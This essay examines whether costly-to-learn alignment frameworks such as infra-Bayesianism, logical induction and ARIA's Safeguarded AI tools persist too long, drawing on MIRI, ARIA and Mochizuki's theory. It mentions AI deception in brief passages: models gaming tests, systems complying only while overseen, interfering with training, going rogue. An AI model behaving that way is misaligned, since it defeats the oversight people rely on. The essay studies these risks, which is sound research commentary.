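MIRI's leaders stopped without a better alternative. They remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and didn't expect their next project to resemble the popular ones. Some staff left, some explored other ideas, and others tried to rescue the programme. Soares still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue it would take time away from looking for a better plan. Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. MIRI had received more than $6 million in support that year, against spending of a little over $7.4 million, and saw no need for a formal fundraiser.

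Soares and Yudkowsky had chosen this programme, and they gave it up publicly after less than four years, so they were evidently able to write off their own work. The case is weaker evidence about custom mathematics, because MIRI kept most of the research confidential and outsiders can't tell how much of a mathematical framework it produced.

MIRI did not give up agent foundations at the same time. In the same update, it named infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's new framework, Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public research of the year.

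### The agent foundations team

MIRI's agent foundations team lasted until the end of June 2024. By then MIRI's leaders had made policy and public communication their priorities, because they no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time unless governments stopped the development of smarter-than-human AI. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it within the organisation. According to MIRI's newsletter, they grew more pessimistic as AI advanced that such work would produce significant results soon enough.

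Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and financial administration but depend on money given specifically for its work. They decided instead to part ways with the team. A MIRI employee explained in the comments that the leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the employee thought it was good that the research existed.

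MIRI could have afforded to keep the team for a while. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) put its annual spending for 2019–2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, and projected $5.6 million for 2024. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It was hiring for communications and AI governance research, as its leaders had chosen to spend the money on work they thought more likely to help.

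Soares co-wrote "Logical Induction", so at least one of the two people behind the decision knew that framework in detail, though he may have been less familiar with the team's later work. The stated objection was that the work would arrive too late. Neither the newsletter nor the employee's comment mentions an error in the mathematics. Readers can assess the objection without learning any of the frameworks, because it depends mostly on how fast AI is advancing.

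One commenter found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's strategy. The commenter argued that if governments halt AI development, the time gained is useful only if someone uses it to work out how to align AI, so MIRI ought to want such research to continue. The employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be useful with or without a halt, but that this line of research didn't have enough support among its leaders. In 2026, after leaving her job at MIRI, Duleba similarly wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research and had only made it a much smaller part of its work.

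Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that agent foundations should be ready for the time when AI could help with research. This argument looks better now than it did in 2024, since AI systems have become very good at proving theorems. But it assumes that the researchers would have definitions worth handing over by then. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off with their own budget and agenda than inside an organisation that had lost hope in their work, and never published the letter.

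The field carried on without MIRI as its main home. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series, with about 35 places. The field was small, but large enough that a researcher could leave MIRI and still have colleagues.

### Garrabrant moves on from logical induction

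Garrabrant had stopped building on logical induction well before he left MIRI. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he told Daniel Filan that the theory takes time for granted, and said, "I don't know what time is yet". He felt he had to go back and rework its foundations. He thought Abram Demski was taking logical induction more seriously than anyone else and doing a lot of work based on it.

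Cartesian frames, from 2020, were one attempt to do this. A frame is like a table with a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each way its environment could be, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. If an agent may or may not take an umbrella, and the day may be wet or dry, the table has four cells. Many such tables can describe the same world. The agent might be a whole company in one table and a single employee in another, with the rest of the company as part of the environment. Researchers can therefore use the theory to study how agents relate to the smaller agents inside them, without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment.

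Garrabrant finished the work dissatisfied. The table assumes that the row and the column can vary independently, so one can take the umbrella in any weather. He wanted to derive this independence from something simpler, which led him to a third framework, finite factored sets. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) presents it as a new way to infer the order of events from statistics.

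The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known method for inferring what causes what, and so what came first, from the pattern of correlations among a set of variables. Someone has to choose those variables first, and if they choose badly, they will look for causes among the wrong ones. Garrabrant starts with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and tries to infer the right variables too.

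Suppose a bag holds counters, each marked 0 or 1 and coloured blue or green, so there are four kinds. A counter is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Its kind can be identified from its number and colour, or from its number and whether it is grue. Each of these pairs of properties is a factorization, meaning a set of properties in which every combination of values picks out exactly one outcome, here a kind of counter. Nothing about the four kinds makes colour a better property than grue.

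We can still distinguish colour from grue statistically. Suppose 30% of the counters are marked 1, 20% are blue, and number and colour are independent. Then 20% of the 1s are grue (the blue ones), and 80% of the 0s are grue (the green ones). So number is independent of colour but not of grue.

Garrabrant uses this to infer an order. The history of a property is the smallest set of underlying factors that settles it, and one property comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Take the independence of number and colour as a sign that their histories have no factor in common. Anyone who knows a counter's colour and whether it is grue can work out its number, so

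$$\text{history(number)} \subseteq \text{history(colour)} \cup \text{history(grue)}.$$

The number's history has no overlap with the colour's, so all of it lies in the history of grue. This means number comes before grue, and the same argument shows that colour does too. Nobody had to record a time or decide in advance that colour was a real property and grue an artificial one.

The weak point is the step from independence to separate histories. Garrabrant's main theorem implies that two properties have separate histories exactly when they are independent under *every* probability distribution that keeps the underlying factors independent. Real data come from only one distribution, and two properties could be independent in it by coincidence.

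Garrabrant built three frameworks in about five years and stopped developing the one that had made him well known. Someone swayed by sunk costs would be expected to keep working on it. He lost less by moving than an outsider might suppose, because he could reuse some of what he knew. He still liked that logical induction lets each trader specialize in one small thing and ignore the rest, and he worked with similarly partial models. He also took from Cartesian frames the idea of an agent inside a larger agent. For example, factored sets can be used to state exactly that if a team affects the world only through its official output, anyone who knows that output learns nothing more about the world from the team's internal discussions.

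He also tried to make the new framework easy to start learning. He had worked out much of it in category theory but published it in terms of plain sets, because he trusted his taste in category theory less and kept changing things when he used it. The plain version also had almost no prerequisites, and he didn't want to add any. It also let him check whether the basic idea was new. He counted how many factorizations a set can have (four for a set of four things, 1,681 for a set of eight) and searched for the sequence in an online encyclopaedia of about 300,000. He was surprised not to find it there, and added it.

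A less flattering account is also possible. In the interview, Garrabrant said that he tended to "keep going backwards into the abstract", while Demski worked more directly towards his goal. Each new framework is more basic than the last and starts with no record of success or failure, so someone who always moves on before applications are expected never finds out whether the earlier frameworks would have worked. Garrabrant told AXRP that he sometimes felt the work wouldn't be useful and that he should do something else. But in *Finite Factored Sets*, a set of slides on the new theory, he rated it by his own taste as "about as exciting as Logical Induction".

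He told Filan that the basic definitions were good enough for his purposes and that he expected to spend his time on applications. Others could extend the theory, for example to infinite sets. The work continued after the team left MIRI. *Factored space models* (December 2024) develops the approach to study causal links between descriptions of a system at different levels of detail.

### Demski keeps his research and changes how he does it

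Demski had been out of a job for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's closure, and he then had to apply for grants and look for work. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that he should continue roughly the same work, and he agreed.

People at MIRI gave this advice just as their organisation stopped paying for the research, but the same research can be a poor use of an organisation's money and still be the best use of one person's time. MIRI could spend a researcher's salary on policy or communications staff who already knew the job. Demski would have had to learn a new field, and would have made little use of what he had learned in more than a decade.

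Demski calls his main research programme Tiling Agents. He studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe. The main difficulty is that an agent designing a more intelligent successor can't predict in detail what the successor will do, so it needs some general ground for trusting it. People who have to decide whether to trust an AI system have the same problem. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is a related result about trusting one's own later conclusions, so his programme still draws on the questions that logical induction helped to answer.

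He has since found funding for 2025 and 2026, taught four people who joined his project in spring 2025, and written two papers on trust between agents. In the first paper, self-modification is a special kind of action that always has the effect the agent intends. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, which is, as he says himself, a modest step towards realism.

He did give up secrecy. Highly secretive work at MIRI had left him with a "somewhat burned-out feeling", and he found it hard to see how it could do any good. He also thinks secrecy slows research because outsiders can't give feedback, though some at MIRI disagree. The confidential programme somewhat supports his view. When it ended, Soares couldn't tell whether the theory or the execution was to blame, and hardly anyone outside MIRI had seen enough to help him find out.

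### ARIA changes the plan

ARIA gave the mathematical tools more money but changed most of the plan around them, the reverse of what MIRI had done.

The Safeguarded AI programme originally had three strands: one to develop the mathematics and software for models and proofs, one to train AI systems to use them, and one to apply the results to real systems such as power grids. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second strand and moved its £18 million to the first. Dalrymple, then still the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that most of the abilities the second strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

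Dalrymple says the deadline for teams to apply was close when he mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose none of them. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says "it didn't occur to me" that they could, but once he saw that it was a real option he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

Dalrymple, who had designed the programme, already believed that the selection would probably come to nothing, but he still planned to hold it until someone less attached to the plan suggested calling it off. Past spending can't explain this, because nobody had yet spent the £18 million. He seems to have carried on because he was following a schedule, and a single question was enough to change that. Because the money was still unspent, the episode is weak evidence of how ARIA would behave if it had to stop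 something it had already paid for.

ARIA then changed the applications. It had planned a second round of funding for physical systems, to demonstrate a way of using AI much safer than offering a general-purpose chatbot to everyone. The demonstration made sense only if developers might still keep the most dangerous models from general release. By early 2026, ARIA had concluded that they would not. It cancelled the second round, let the existing projects finish, and moved the main focus of the applications to cybersecurity.

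In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gave another reason for the new direction. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. She thought countries had become less likely to agree on this in time, so the programme would instead try to make society harder to damage, beginning with its software.

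Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along their own wires, but now often send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Computing projects also give quicker feedback than physical ones, which matters more if little time is left. He also saw a use for the tools in training AI. A model that learns to write programs by passing tests can learn to cheat on them, but cheating is much harder if the model has to supply a proof that covers every possible input.

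Some of these changes affected the theory, which ARIA had narrowed in autumn 2025. But when Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, ARIA announced that the contracts, funding and objectives for the mathematical tools would stay the same. Both directors understood the mathematics. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, so she already had a stake in it when she decided to continue.

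### Dalrymple changes his mind

Dalrymple has gone further than ARIA in giving up the original plan. When he set out the idea in 2022, he predicted that it would take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, another critic of unsafe AI development, thought 30 to 60 more likely. The tools are still on course for the early end of Dalrymple's range, but he told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that the original strategy would have needed everything to be ready by then.

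That strategy depended on every group with enough computing power to be dangerous agreeing to use a safe method. He no longer thinks this is politically possible. He cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a huge Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. The project may fail, but China's leaders have some reason to think it will succeed, which makes a deal to slow down less attractive to them. He still believes the method is technically feasible, and he allows that a serious warning, such as an AI system unexpectedly turning on people, could lead countries to cooperate.

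He has also become much less worried about what AI systems will want. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, down from over 70% in 2022. He believes that some moral claims are simply true, that wisdom is the ability to recognise them, and that recent models are becoming wiser as well as more capable. In April 2026 he announced Alignment with Awakening, an approach to alignment based on these beliefs. It relies on training an AI system to judge its own behaviour wisely, rather than on proofs about what the system can do.

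Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also began to praise Hitler. This suggests that a model's good and bad tendencies are connected, so training it in one virtue could improve the others. The rest comes from his own conversations with each new model. He says he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else, although he had spent years arguing that people should trust an AI system's work only if it came with a proof.

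He still backs the tools because he has found another use for them. He expects that some AI systems will go rogue and that many more will be good. The good systems could defend people against the rogue ones by working together, but each would need a way to verify that the other good systems' work was sound. They could do this by exchanging proofs.

One can see all this as a search for new uses for an existing framework. At first the proofs were supposed to protect people from untrusted AI systems. ARIA then presented the tools as a way to secure software and train better models, and Dalrymple now wants trustworthy AI systems to use them with one another. The uses changed within about a year while the main product stayed the same. People attached to the product would behave like this, and would probably be sincere about each new use.

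But the tools could also have several uses, which would make them worth building even after the original one is gone. People wanted software that attackers can't break long before ARIA existed, and that need doesn't depend on what China does or on whether moral claims are true. AI has also made proofs much easier to produce, which makes a good system for storing and checking them more valuable. ARIA also cancelled a whole strand and a planned funding round, so it did not protect everything it had started.

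This more favourable view fits the software better than the theory. Engineers verified the seL4 microkernel without a general language for systems that mix physics, software and chance, and a verified firewall probably doesn't need one either. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be little evidence of whether the world-modelling mathematics was worth developing. Ammann plans to move from software to hardware and then to physical systems, where the theory should matter more, but the programme ends in 2027. The most informative test would be whether engineers outside the theory group choose the theory over something simpler.

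### Kosoy and Appel continue

Kosoy and Appel have worked on infra-Bayesianism since they introduced it in August 2020. Kosoy came to alignment around 2015 from a long career in software engineering, and was working on it full time by AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In the *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she recalls that support let her spend more time on this research and less on other things.

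Kosoy's work was based partly at the Israeli organisation ALTER, where she is still director of AI research, although ALTER (2024) reported that it was splitting off the mathematical work. She now runs CORAL with Appel. According to her LessWrong profile, she is also a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and her doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL and ALTER. Being in Moran's group gives her some regular contact with people who can judge the mathematics but did not help to invent the framework.

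Kosoy lists five sources of money for one year's spending: ARIA, a donor lottery (in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and MIRI. The grants from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund went to Kosoy personally. So MIRI was helping to fund one custom framework around the time it parted with the team that had produced others, or shortly before.

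A small group with several funders is harder to close down, because if one leaves, as ARIA may have done when it closed its learning theory project, the others can keep the work going. But each funder may be reassured by the others' support, even if none of them has examined the mathematics closely. Nothing published shows how carefully any of the five examined it. The failed appeal for a third researcher suggests that the support has limits.

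Kosoy and Appel have kept infra-Bayesianism for over six years, but their focus has changed. They began with very general objects and an update rule, moved to physicalism in 2021, and by 2024 and 2025 were proving regret bounds with the simpler credal sets. In 2020, MIRI valued the framework largely because it seemed relevant to many problems, including decision theory, agents that are part of their world, and the combination of probability with logic. The conference papers since then cover a narrower subject, but specialists can check their results.

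CORAL's present plans go beyond infra-Bayesianism. One of its three main projects is about how a learner can use the fact that complicated things are made of simpler parts, which might let it learn from far less data and could help explain why deep learning works. Another is about agents that reason about their own thinking. It includes the question that logical induction addressed, how to be uncertain about mathematics, and the problem of traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. For example, an agent can't safely learn what a row of levers does by pulling each one if one of them would destroy it. Kosoy's summary mentions infra-Bayesianism only in the third project, which is about several agents that have to reason about one another.

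These changes make it less likely that Kosoy and Appel are just defending what they built. They have dropped parts of the framework they found they didn't need, and have worked on problems it may not solve. Physicalism is an exception, because the alignment proposal based on it remains one of the group's goals even though much less of the supporting theory exists. In the funding request, Kosoy lists an unsuccessful research direction as one way the project could fail, but doesn't say what result would show that this had happened.

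## Do learning costs keep a framework alive too long?

Kosoy and Appel have few readers who could tell them if it was time to stop, and anyone who builds a custom framework is in much the same position. The worry that such frameworks last too long comes down to an argument like this:

1. Knowledge of a custom framework is worth little outside it, so people who have that knowledge lose a lot by leaving.
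2. The same people judge whether the work should continue.
3. Outsiders can't check their judgement without first paying the entry cost.
4. No experiment forces a verdict.
5. Custom frameworks therefore tend to continue after their prospects have become poor.

Insiders might still stop at the right time when nobody can check them, so the argument also needs a reason to expect them to err towards continuing. The sunk-cost effect is one possible reason, but they could err in that direction even if past effort had no influence on them.

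### Insiders and their funders

A researcher and a funder can face different choices. In the earlier worked example, a researcher with three years left produces 3.0 units by staying in the framework and 2.6 by moving to another field, so the researcher is right to stay. But the funder is right to stop paying, because the same salary could hire someone who already works in the other field and would produce 3.9. If the funder takes the researcher's "I should carry on" as advice about the budget, the framework lasts too long, although nobody has misjudged its value.

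Insiders are also a selected group. Suppose ten people learn a framework and form honest estimates of its chance of success, spread evenly from 1% to 19%, with an average of 10%. The four whose estimates are below 8% leave. The remaining six have an average estimate of 14%, and they are the experts a funder will consult.

The argument is strongest for the most custom parts of a framework, such as the bridge transform or ARIA's most general theory of how systems combine, because skill in them is hardest to use elsewhere. These parts also have the fewest outside readers.

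Insiders seldom decide alone whether work on a framework continues. MIRI's leaders parted with a team that wanted to continue, ARIA closed Kosoy's project, and donors declined to pay for a third researcher at CORAL. Funders can conclude that ten more years is too long without following a proof, but to find out whether the mathematics will eventually work, they have to ask someone who understands it, and nearly everyone who does is an insider.

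### Checking superimitation from outside

Even people in the same field can find a framework too much work to check. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a 2026 post by an agent foundations researcher, argues that the main difficulty of alignment is getting things in the right order. An AI system probably has to learn what people want by interacting with them, because nobody can write it down in advance. But a system competent enough to learn this way is also competent enough to interfere with its own training.

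Computational superimitation, the alignment proposal that Kosoy and Appel built on infra-Bayesian physicalism, is an attempt to specify the alignment target in advance, so the post's author has a strong reason to criticize it. But the author doesn't say which of its assumptions is wrong, only that it makes assumptions "which very few people understand well enough to question". The author hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then try to build a superintelligent AI.

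Kosoy, answering for herself and CORAL, said she hopes people will build such an AI from superimitation or a descendant of it, but only after much more work on the theory. She would want to reduce its assumptions to a simple core, study what follows from them, and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. She would also want researchers to build scaled-down models and use interpretability tools to examine what happens inside them. She would go ahead only when she could no longer wait for stronger evidence, because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

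Her group would probably have to do most of this checking itself. The interpretability tools are supposed to come from the theory too, so a fault in the theory could affect both the model and the tools for inspecting it. Outsiders could help most with the connections to other fields. A cognitive scientist who hasn't learned the bridge transform can still judge whether an account of human goals fits real people, if someone states the account in ordinary terms.

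Kosoy says she welcomes careful criticism and would support a worldwide moratorium that also bound her own group. Without one, she won't promise to wait for academic consensus, which she expects never to come. She may be right, since few academics will take the time to learn the theory. But that leaves insiders to judge it in a rush, when a mistake would do the most harm.

Outsiders can already check some results without understanding them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote the rest, building on existing libraries of checked proofs. AI systems could probably check theorems about superimitation in the same way. But a critic of superimitation would mainly want to question how it defines an agent and a user's goals,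 whereas nobody disputes the definitions in Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Theory before experiment

None of this would matter much if a simple experiment could show whether a framework works. People could then judge the framework without learning it, just as passengers can see that a plane flies without studying aerodynamics.

Kosoy does want experiments, but only after the theory is well developed. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) describes her "conservative metastrategy", a plan for how a whole civilisation should approach alignment. People would stop as much other work on AI capabilities as they could and develop the mathematical theory of agents until it supported alignment methods they could trust. They would then test the theory in ways that would do little damage if it were wrong. They would return to the theory after a bad result and try something more ambitious after a good one,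 continuing until they could deploy an AI system able to defend against dangerous ones.

She contrasts this with the plan that the more safety-conscious AI labs present as theirs, which is to make a more capable system, align it, check the result and repeat. She objects that knowledge of how to build each system may leak to less careful people before anyone has aligned it, and that the checks may not work, because an AI system could go along with people's wishes only while they have power over it. She adds that progress may come in jumps that make earlier alignment methods useless. If she is right, theory has to come first, and years without experiments are to be expected.

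Under this plan, a failed test always leads back to theory. Researchers might switch to a completely different theory of agents, but nothing in the plan would lead them to conclude that mathematics was the wrong tool. To people who doubt that such a theory is possible, Kosoy replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying anything else. That is a good reason to begin, but it gives no way to judge when the attempt has been serious enough. Infra-Bayesianism has had a permanent team of two, so Kosoy could fairly say, now or in ten years, that the serious attempt hasn't happened yet.

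A commenter on her post thought she had conflated going slowly with relying on mathematics. The commenter argued that a civilisation could also go slowly with machine learning and psychology, which use mathematics but rarely depend on proofs. The commenter saw "a good bit of mathophilia or maybe physics envy" in alignment research, and no evidence that mathematics was the right approach. Someone asked whether less rigorous fields might be too immature to produce safe AI. The commenter agreed that the habits of other fields don't establish the right way to build AI, but still saw only intuitions and preferences in favour of mathematics.

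Love of mathematics may well explain why people choose this work. Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that she "always was a math nerd" and that her advantages lie in mathematics, not policy. That is a sensible reason for her to do mathematics, but it gives a funder less reason to pay for it. Her stronger argument, which a commenter also made against MIRI's decision, is that time gained through regulation is useful only if someone does the research. In the same interview, she said she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, which left room for a long theoretical programme. Her conditions for using superimitation now allow for the possibility that time runs out before that programme is finished.

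### Altair's essay and its critics

Alex Altair has even less use for experiments at present. He calls agent foundations "not really math, not really science", and in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) he says he finds it hard even to think how an experiment would be relevant to his work. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks AI researchers are in the opposite position, because they know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know what these will produce. He believes people already know enough to find the answers by thinking, just as a set of axioms already settles whether a conjecture is true. He can't experiment on very powerful agents because they don't exist and would be too dangerous to create for the purpose. He also thinks existing models don't yet show the behaviour he wants to understand.

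Altair compares his work with the theory of computation. Once people had the right definition of a computation, they could prove important results about computers, whatever the machines would be made from. He claims that Alan Turing developed the theory in order to build better computers. Commenters replied that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic, and Altair admitted he wasn't very confident about his claim. If the practical benefits were a by-product, the example is a weaker precedent for people who set out to produce a useful theory.

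The longest reply came from an anonymous critic who doesn't work in AI safety. The critic's main complaint is that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat mathematical definition. The critic also thinks there is plenty to test a theory of agents on, since people are agents of a sort and so are current AI models, which anyone can experiment on cheaply. If a theory doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first very powerful AI system, which may be just as messy inside.

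Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a very large share of scientific progress comes from ideas reached mainly by thinking, such as Einstein's work on relativity. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists then looked hard at experiments and threw out the mistaken ideas. The critic had also quoted the researcher Richard Ngo, who once compared studying intelligence to finding out what makes start-ups succeed, where experimenting gets further than elegant equations. Ngo then joined the discussion to say he had changed his mind "dramatically" and now thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

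In his replies, Altair took a more moderate position than in the essay. By experiments he had meant things like training neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions fit the world, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After "three and change years" he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. His position is coherent, but until he has such a theory, no observation can count against the work, and he gives no date by which he expects that to change. His view that he can learn little from existing models is also getting harder to defend. A team of AI agents that can divide up a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and check one another's work must show at least some of the behaviour that a theory of agents is about.

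Mateusz Bagiński suggested that a theory of agents might turn out to resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers prove some things but also have to observe and simulate. Both sides had mostly overlooked this possibility. His example is Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's energy use to its size. An animal 16 times as heavy as another uses only about eight times as much energy. Biologists noticed this pattern before theorists explained it from the networks that carry resources around the body. If agents are like animals in this respect, a theorist who never looks at data may not know what needs explaining.

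Some people in the field do make predictions. Cole Wyeth predicted that language models, without further training, would be fairly good at predicting data from Solomonoff's universal distribution, which gives more weight to the outputs of shorter programs. He says they apparently are, though he calls the evidence "very loose". But Solomonoff's theory isn't a custom framework, and hardly anyone would have left agent foundations if the prediction had failed. A practical failure needn't end a research programme either. By the critic's account, John Wentworth once tried to turn his theory of agents into a practical product, failed, and didn't seem very worried.

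A proof can also show, without an experiment, that a framework doesn't do what its builders hoped. Appel and Kosoy might have found, for example, that an agent with credal sets can't learn anything interesting, and they would have had to take that seriously. But proofs can't show that a framework's definitions fit real AI systems, and nothing has yet forced researchers to decide whether they do.

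### Sound work that nobody reads

Outsiders who can't check a framework may dismiss it even if it is sound. Suppose a framework takes 400 hours to check and would save the reader 4,000 hours if sound. Checking it makes sense only if the chance that it is sound is above 10%. If everyone puts that chance at 5%, nobody checks it, and nobody finds out whether they were wrong to dismiss it.

Funders may then treat the lack of readers as evidence against the framework, but this evidence is very weak. If 95% of worthless frameworks and 85% of sound ones go unread, a funder who initially gave the framework a 10% chance of being sound should lower that only to about 9%.

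Learning costs can therefore end a framework too early as well as keep it alive too long. Which is more likely depends largely on who controls the funding. Insiders with their own budget will probably continue for too long, while outsiders may stop funding the work too soon, and most theorists in AI safety depend on outside funding. This doesn't refute the original argument, but it makes survival a poor guide to quality, because good frameworks may be abandoned and bad ones may continue.

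Stopping too soon is especially harmful if nobody can make up the lost time later. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares argues that alignment may need a lot of research in which each step depends on the one before, so many talented people arriving near the deadline couldn't do it in parallel. Among other examples, he compares this research to Alexander Grothendieck's work on algebraic geometry, probably the most successful custom framework in modern mathematics.

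### Schemes and inter-universal Teichmüller theory

Algebraic geometry is the study of shapes defined by equations. Grothendieck rebuilt it from the late 1950s onwards around objects called schemes, which keep information that a plain list of solutions loses. The equations $x = 0$ and $x^2 = 0$ both have 0 as their only solution, but the scheme for $x^2 = 0$ records that this solution is double. It counts as double because the two solutions of $x^2 = 0.01$, 0.1 and −0.1, merge as the right-hand side shrinks to zero. Schemes also let mathematicians study an equation in many number systems at once. No whole number satisfies $x^2 + 1 = 0$, but $x = 2$ does if only remainders after division by 5 matter, because $2^2 + 1 = 5$, which leaves remainder 0.

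Grothendieck's theory of schemes took enormous effort to learn. The main account, which he and Jean Dieudonné began publishing in 1960, ran to more than 1,500 pages and covered only four of the 13 chapters they had planned. The main test of the theory was a set of conjectures by André Weil about how many solutions equations have in finite number systems. Bernard Dwork proved the first of them in 1960 without using schemes, so sceptics had a reasonable case at first. But Grothendieck and his colleagues soon proved it by their own methods and went on to prove more, and his former student Pierre Deligne proved the last one in 1974. By then many younger geometers had learned the theory, and it is now the standard language of algebraic geometry.

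Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released his inter-universal Teichmüller theory in 2012, in four long papers. Its most famous claimed result is a proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor such that $a + b = c$, and compares $c$ with the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than 32. The conjecture is that $c$ is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, for any power above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many such sums have a $c$ larger than the product raised to that power.

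In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that the proof fails where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating objects as identical when it has to keep them separate. In 2021, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that mathematicians had "lost interest and moved on". Kirti Joshi takes a third position, arguing that an earlier theorem Mochizuki relies on is too weak for its purpose, but that Joshi's own theory repairs this and includes Mochizuki's as a special case.

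The question was still open in July 2026, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The project's members are trying to prepare the theory for checking in Lean. Many of them still couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows, and they couldn't tell whether the proof has a gap or they don't yet understand it well enough.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes how the effort of learning his theory keeps the dispute over it going. He says other mathematicians lack the motivation to study his papers unless something, such as a clear summary, first gives them confidence that the theory is right. He tells them that the logic is simple but that understanding it properly requires studying the papers in detail, and they find it inconceivable that such a deep result could follow from simple logic. He hopes Lean will break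 this circle. In April his group had outlined the last part of the disputed step in Lean, starting from an intermediate statement that doesn't appear in the original papers. Sceptics could accept that part and still doubt the part before it.

Both theories took years to learn, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why mathematicians adopted only one of them. A big difference is that people who had learned only part of the theory of schemes could compare it with theorems they already knew and prove new ones that other geometers wanted. Mochizuki's main result comes after the disputed step, so a reader who gives up halfway gains much less. Infra-Bayesianism's regret bounds are like schemes in this respect, because specialists can use them without learning physicalism. Superimitation is like Mochizuki's theory, because it won't make anything safer until every step of it works. Two famous cases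 can't establish a general rule, especially since people remember them because of how they turned out.

A dispute like this can also affect neighbouring work. Anabelian geometry, which Mochizuki helped to develop before his disputed theory, studies how far a shape can be recovered from certain symmetries. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, mathematicians are now trying to free the field from its association with the dispute. If superimitation failed publicly, the reputation of the regret bounds could suffer in the same way.

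### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can say in advance what would make them stop. CORAL could name a date by which it expects an efficient algorithm for the problems where Appel and Kosoy have only an inefficient one. Altair could name a date by which his theory should predict something about existing AI systems. Such deadlines may end good work that is slow. Suppose a sound framework has a 20% chance each year of producing its first important result, and an unsound one has no chance. After five years, there is still a 33% chance that a sound framework has produced no important result. A funder who began at even odds should therefore still think a framework without one is 25% likely to be sound. This makes a missed date a better reason for a review or a smaller budget than for immediate closure. Deadlines also tempt people to choose results they know they can get in time.

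Publishing outside the community brings in reviewers who have nothing to lose if the framework fails, as the conference papers did for infra-Bayesianism. The publisher has to be independent, however. Mochizuki's four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by his own institute, and few doubters changed their minds. Outside reviewers also favour questions their own field cares about, and they don't usually judge whether a theorem will help make AI safe. A group that depended on conference papers would probably spend less time on physicalism, the part of infra-Bayesianism most directly aimed at safety.

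Better explanations would make frameworks easier for everyone to learn, but researchers get little credit for writing them. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes a change in *If math is more than proof* (2026). Because AI can now produce proofs that don't improve anyone's understanding, he suggests giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. Universities would have to find people to judge the explanations, and judging them is less clear-cut than checking a proof. A skilful explanation can also make an unsound framework look attractive.

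Funders could pay mathematicians with no stake in a framework to review it. If two of them spent four months each on infra-Bayesianism at $10,000 a month, the review would cost $80,000, a fifth of what CORAL's work recently cost in a year. If the work would otherwise continue for five more years at that rate, it would cost another $2 million, so the review would be worth its price if it had more than a 4% chance of rightly ending the work at once. The review might instead persuade someone to pay for the third researcher. Four months may be far too short, though. The LANA group began preparing in autumn 2023, aimed to be neutral and kept talking to Mochizuki, yet almost three years later it had not reached a verdict. Reviewers who spend that long on a framework also acquire a stake in it.

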